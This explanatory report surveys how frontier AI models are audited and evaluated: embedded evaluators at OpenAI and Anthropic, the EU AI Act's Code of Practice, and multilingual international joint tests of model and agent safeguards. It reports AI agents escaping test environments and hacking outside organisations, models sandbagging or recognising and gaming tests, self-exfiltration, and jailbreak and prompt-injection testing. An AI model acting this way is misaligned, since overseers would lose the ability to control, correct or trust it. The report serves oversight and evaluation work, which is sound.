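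Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests the company granted or refused. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model. If that model turns out to be the most deceptive, the public report won't mention it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions.

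In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. Talking to staff matters, she said, because they tell outsiders what they are missing. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

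OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge.

By early December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the access limits might leave Apollo Research without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo can't tell whether a model would work against its developers, that is worth publishing too, as long as readers don't take it as reassurance.

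### Payment, social ties and the power to say no

Companies usually pay their own auditors, both in finance and under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client, which is why financial auditors must follow legal rules on independence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to explore other ways of being paid.

Some evaluators already avoid fees. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and can't take gifts from employees of frontier developers. But the companies it assesses give it a significant amount of free model access, and if they withdrew it, METR would have to pay for access or do less research. Transluce is taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and relays a report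 that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

Auditors can also have social ties to the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be one because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

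Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to support, because METR published criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning in both May and November, though it agreed both times that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep training. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

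Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access, because an auditor who knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

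When auditors work on a developer's premises and equipment, leaks are less likely, but the developer has more control over how the auditors work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team would then have to trust those members, and the public would have to trust the team.

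### Auditing without agreed criteria

Even a fully independent auditor needs verifiable claims and reliable ways to test them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and models may do well on the available tests simply because training taught them to.

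Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the auditor's conclusions. They would allow summarised or redacted public reports as long as boards, executives and in some cases regulators received the full version. METR's November assessment is a hard case for Cotra's approach, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before outsiders could judge it.

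Evaluators have begun to standardise how they describe their working conditions. Transluce will document the terms of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A shared standard should make it easier to compare how much freedom different assessors have, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

The bank's task is easier because it can write its own criteria into the auditor's contract. It might require that fewer than one in 1,000 hidden payment messages succeed, and that the auditor repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model. About 3,000 varied attempts without a success would meet that requirement at the usual 95% confidence level, at least for the kinds of attack the auditor tried. No developer or auditor has yet agreed on an equivalent test for whether a frontier model would escape its developer's control.

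## What does the European Union require?

The bank can write its own test into a contract with the model's developer. In the European Union, the law may also require the developer to test the model. The EU's AI Act has one set of testing rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for powerful models already apply, but in 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk systems.

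The bank's assistant probably falls outside both sets, because the bank did not develop the model and answering questions about fees is not a high-risk use. But since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

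A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The Act calls the model's developer its "provider" and gives providers extra duties if the model poses a systemic risk. The *Article 55* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes the legal definition. The risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on them. A fault in the bank's help pages affects the bank's customers, but a fault in the underlying model could affect the users of thousands of products.

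According to activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model itself, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers do. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters by the pieces of text it was trained on, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text, that gives:

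6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model would be just over the threshold. Regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has tested a model, but it measures computing rather than danger, and computing gets cheaper. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

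### What Article 55 demands

Providers of these models have four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 sets no pass mark or minimum number of attacks, and it doesn't require outside testers. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

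The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55, but it can show that it complies with the Act in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

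### When evaluations are due

The chapter, which is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a four-step process for assessing a model:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.
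2. **Analyse them.** The company evaluates the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The company sets its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin.
4. **Act on the decision.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.

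| When | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| During development | Lighter evaluations, often automated, at points the company chooses in advance |
| Before the model goes on the EU market | The full assessment, and a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the case for safety | A new full assessment and an updated report |
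| After an incident, near miss or other event that undermines that case | The same, within a reasonable time |
| Every six months, for the company's most capable models | An updated report, with some exceptions |

The Model Report has to explain how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may get most of the evidence after the company releases the model. The Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release.

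The developer may therefore have to repeat its assessment before selling a much more capable version of the bank's model. That assessment covers systemic risks, so the bank would still have to check whether the new version quotes the right fees.

### How good the evaluations have to be

Appendix 3 of the Code requires the full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Companies can demonstrate it with large enough samples, repeated runs, and checks that the training data did not include test questions. External validity means that the result also holds in real use, and companies can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. A company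 can show this by giving the AI Office its code and data or by having outsiders repeat the work.

The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that draw out what a model can do. Evaluators must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and give it tools like those it will have in real use. If criminals could fine-tune a model and connect it to hacking software, testing it with plain prompts would not be enough. Evaluators must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming on tests. Some of this was already normal practice in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible limits on the amount of text in cyber tests. For weapons-related tests, it records pass@5 results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

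Evaluation teams need expertise in testing and in the risk being evaluated, plus enough computing power and engineering support. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Where appropriate, teams also get access to the model's internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. These evaluators can't depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through shared management, and they must get the same adequate access, time and information as internal teams. The signatory can't store or analyse what the evaluators type into the model during these tests unless they give permission.

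Under one of two exceptions, a company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must also be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.

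So the decision to skip outside testing depends partly on benchmark scores. Suppose the reference model can answer 80% of a certain kind of question and the new one 84%. On a test of 200 questions, the new model would still score no higher about 15% of the time, if chance affects the two scores independently. The Code reduces the chance of missing a real gain by requiring a safety margin for measurement error and by applying the rule to every relevant benchmark. But it lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A newly assessed model can serve as the next reference, so small gains could add up.

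### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, signatories monitor their models for new evidence about systemic risk. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums, and logging that protects privacy. A company that sells its own chatbot must monitor the model inside it. For products made by others, such as the bank's assistant, the developer must tell customers how to report serious incidents. The Code's monitoring is narrower than NIST's six categories, which include slow replies and confused users.

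The company also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. By contrast, Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models from its pilot with OpenAI. The Code's right of access wouldn't apply to those models, because it covers models on the market.

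The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

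The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports go to regulators. The Code sets no deadline for telling the victim, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's month-long delay in contacting Australia's Medicare.

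### High-risk systems

Suppose the bank builds a second AI system to judge whether customers can repay a loan. Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with several uses in hiring, education and policing.

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use, the provider must do a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Providers do the assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including credit, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body to do it. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

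None of this applies yet. The law firm Steptoe reports that the amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where those laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties.

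### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are putting it into practice. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. When the Code came out in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta refused to sign. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it does not commit them to test for systemic risk.

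Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. The Office can now demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

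An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the AI Office can test a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the machines that run the model. It can have any access that the provider's employees have, and more if it needs it. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. When it appoints outside experts, it looks at their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

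On paper, this is much stronger than the access OpenAI and Anthropic have given their embedded evaluators, because companies can't refuse it. But the AI Office has few people to use it. In June, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone.

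So far, the AI Office is publicly known to have used only its power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

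In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. A request does not mean that the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the August requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

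### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The agents in those cases escaped during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, a provider could run a dangerous test on an unreleased model without breaking Article 55.

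The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 of the AI Act partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

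The answer also affects incident reports. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. If the research exclusion covers such tests, OpenAI could argue that it had no legal duty to report. A company that has signed the Code would find that argument harder to make in public, since signatories agree to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

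### Too much burden, or too many exceptions?

Some developers think the Code goes further than the law, and Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign it. Critics of compulsory outside testing add that Recital 114 lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that there are few qualified evaluators, and that the science is young. They are right about the recital, but the Code is voluntary and doesn't require outside testing when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

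The burden could also fall on the wrong companies. The safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or let providers quickly contest the label. The Code already allows smaller companies to give less detail in their reports.

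A company sets its own risk tiers, decides whether its model is similarly safe, and judges whether its search for an evaluator was good enough, but it has to justify these decisions to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence or test the model itself. The exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator is harder to use than in 2025. OpenAI found four outside assessors in November 2026, so a leading developer would struggle to show that nobody suitable was available.

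These replies depend on enforcement. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that information requests alone are not enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with a recall could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider solves the problem. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers are in place but thinks the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support.

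### Where the Code and NIST's guidance differ

The Code is more demanding of frontier developers than NIST's guidance is, but it covers far fewer organisations and kinds of failure.

| Subject | Code of Practice | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Developers of the most powerful models | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Optional; staff who did not build the system can do the review |
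| Unacceptable risk | The signatory agrees not to go ahead | The AI 800-1 draft suggests options such as delaying release |
| Incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | Voluntary practices for preparing, responding and reporting |
| Tests with ordinary users | Field testing is not among the listed methods | ARIA includes field testing |
| Statistics | Brief examples, such as adequate sample sizes | AI 800-3 explains how to estimate accuracy and uncertainty |

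The safety chapter applies to models, and takes the products built on them into account only as far as they affect systemic risk. A developer could therefore follow all of it without finding out that the bank's customers mistake a mortgage estimate for a binding quote. The bank also can't rely on seeing the developer's full Model Report, because signatories send it to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

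## What do other international bodies and governments ask for?

Most guidance from outside the United States and the European Union is voluntary, and groups of governments wrote much of it together. A recurring concern is that tests before release poorly predict how a system will behave in use.

### The evaluation gap

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the fullest international account of this problem, which they call the "evaluation gap". The report reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the series began after governments met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

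Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap partly to weak external validity and partly to weak construct validity, since a model may use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Testers also can't think of every way a system might fail. Researchers have bypassed some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

The clearest evidence concerns external validity. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed. A bank that asked its supplier for a friendlier assistant could therefore rerun its 1,000 questions, get 94% again and miss the new errors. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions also found unsafe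 or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. These studies show a gap between benchmark scores and behaviour in use, but not how large it is for a typical product.

Red teaming closes only part of the gap, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether its results are reproducible at all.

In 2025, after inconclusive tests, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

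The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Its evidence stops at the end of November 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that escaped from test environments the following summer. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the report and describes a growing consensus that the gap needs closing, even among governments that regulate AI in very different ways.

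### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main group in which governments work together on the gap. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK is its coordinator for 2026.

The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name omits "Safety", and the Network now concentrates on the science of measurement. The American centre had dropped the same word from its own name six months earlier.

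Members take part for different reasons. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* instead emphasises trust and confident adoption. Members can probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on what a government should do about the result.

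In February 2026, the Network published eight points of consensus from the San Diego discussions. Several resemble its later advice on automated evaluation, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. Another is that evaluators should test systems in different languages and cultures, as members had already tried doing, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

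The Network ran its first joint test in November 2024 and its second in February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the second test, which compared model safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

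The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of it. Some prompts asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations. The rest were jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. A third model marked the answers, and people then checked its marks.

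On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

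The marking model was less reliable in some languages than in others. Its verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. For example, one prompt was about DNA-testing a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it for explaining how to go ahead with the test.

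Translation also caused problems. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe copyright, including that of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's annotators pointed out that Eliot's work had been out of copyright there since 2016, so a model that refused would just have been unhelpful. They recommended considering local law and culture when choosing prompts.

Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The main results still come from a single run in each language. Most languages also had few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

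### Testing agents

In the third exercise, in July 2025, members tested agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

For the first half, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The agents had simulated tools, such as email and file search, and faced three kinds of task:

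- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, as in the penny payment. The agent had to ignore or reject the instruction. It failed if it refused the user's own request.
- The user's request was harmless but vague or unintentionally risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent had to do the task safely or ask for clarification.

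The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Even the highest agent scores were below the lowest category score in the second exercise, in which the models only answered questions. Seah and colleagues say this suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The pass rates also reflect both safety and competence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because a tool didn't work. France's team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

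Canada's results in Farsi show how misleading a test can be when it mixes safety with competence. The smaller agent did about 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. When Canada's team read the records, they found that the agent was often trying to do the harmful thing but couldn't use the tools well enough in Farsi to finish. A tester who checked only whether the harm occurred would have concluded that the agent was safer in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

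With 156 tasks, even fairly large differences could be due to chance. The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that 9.7-point gap would run from about −1 to 21 points. Because the Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, a task-by-task comparison might give a narrower interval.

Models were worse at marking agents than at marking answers. One marking model's labels differed from people's on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41%. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both marking models classed the request as harmless. In another case, a marking model recorded an "outright refusal" even though its own notes said the agent had begun a harmful task.

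Two members varied the method. France used a different agent and changed the marking model's instructions so that it no longer had to identify the type of task and also recorded whether tools had failed. South Korea ran the larger agent at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, but one did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family, and the testers could not establish why.

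### What changes a hacking score

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. They gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark. Each model normally had ten attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The testers then changed one condition at a time.

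| What the testers changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect; Cybench was much harder |
| Temperature | Higher settings hurt one model and made little difference to the other |
| The agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the token limit to 5 million | Almost none for the model they tested on both benchmarks |

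On InterCode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. Repeating the tasks reduced uncertainty about the success rate, but only up to about five attempts.

A keyword search of the records found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of the other's. These faults were not apparent from the scores. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it.

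The testers chose these models to learn about methods, and all of the models are now old, so the pass rates aren't a sound basis for judging a current product. The practical lessons, such as checking that a task can be completed before counting failures, should stay useful for longer.

### Questions the Network has left open

Members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they have not settled how, and they disagree about how flexible a reporting template should be. Around the Seoul meeting in July 2026, three members published suggestions, which the AI Security Institute summarised. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, except details that could help attackers or contaminate later tests. France advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can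 then run a light test and test further only if it finds something.

Singapore recommended testing AI systems in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. The Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### The G7 code of conduct

The Network publishes advice for evaluators. The Hiroshima code of conduct, which G7 leaders agreed in October 2023, is for organisations that develop advanced AI. The first two of its 11 actions deal most directly with testing.

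Under the first action, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should combine internal and independent external testing, using methods such as red teaming, at several points, especially before release. The risks include help with weapons or cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harm to society such as discrimination. Under the second action, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release. The code also encourages them to reward outsiders who report problems.

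The code's text goes further than NIST's guidance because it treats independent external testing as a normal part of the work. But it doesn't define independence, set a minimum amount of testing or give anyone the power to check compliance. A developer that paid a consultant for two days of test attacks could reasonably claim to have followed the first action.

### What companies have reported

The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a voluntary questionnaire launched in February 2025 and based on the code's 11 actions. Companies use it to report on their practices, and the OECD publishes the reports.

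The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 19 companies in the first batch of reports, from April 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. An OECD summary (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu among the participants.

Many companies reported adversarial testing, and a growing number use AI tools to test other AI systems. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, larger companies often focused on risks to society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones looked at risks in their own sector. Several used "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders learn from each attack as it happens.

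These reports are the companies' own accounts. They show that companies now commonly report red teaming, but not how thorough it was or what it found. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found that preparing the reports was useful to companies internally and externally. The framework's flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part, but it also made their reports hard to compare and left it unclear who was supposed to read them and why.

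The OECD has since released a second version open to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so the bank could now submit its own report. The OECD will base its next review on reports received by 1 September 2026.

### Singapore: testing the finished application

Singapore's advice is closer to the bank's problem because it concerns applications built on somebody else's model. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a Starter Kit for companies that test such applications. The draft it released for comment in May 2025 focused on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which is the risk that red teaming tests for.

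The kit also helps a company decide which errors matter most. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers evaluators to the kit for choosing between recall and precision. If 100 of the bank's next 1,000 conversations are reports of fraud, recall is the share of those 100 that the system finds. Precision is the share of the conversations it flags as fraud reports that really are fraud reports.

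| Setting | Conversations flagged as fraud | Real fraud reports among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 150 | 95 | 95% | 63% |
| Strict | 80 | 76 | 76% | 95% |

The strict setting has better precision, but it would miss 24 customers who reported fraud. The bank would probably prefer the cautious setting and accept 55 false alarms. When screening job applications, it might choose differently, depending on whether it was more worried about missing good candidates or interviewing weak ones.

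IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after Singapore's open-source testing tools, also piloted independent testing in early 2025. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants' main difficulty was deciding what to test, because the risks depended so much on how each organisation used its system. Hardly any participants had suitable test data at the start, so they had to create realistic and unusual cases, often with help from AI.

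The pilot also found that testing only the final output may not be enough. The bank's assistant first retrieves a help page and then writes an answer from it. A tester who checked which page it had retrieved would have traced the wrong overdraft fee to an outdated page straight away. Participants found language models useful for marking if people had calibrated them, which fits the Network's results.

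The organisations volunteered, and the pilot didn't measure whether testing reduced harm later. It does show that outside testing is practical for ordinary businesses as well as for frontier developers. IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. In January 2026, Singapore added a governance framework for agents. It recommends introducing agents gradually and continuing to test and monitor them after launch.

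### Japan: a procedure for red teaming

The Japan AI Safety Institute published its guide to red teaming in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide is for organisations that develop or provide systems containing a large language model. It divides red teaming into 15 steps in three phases.

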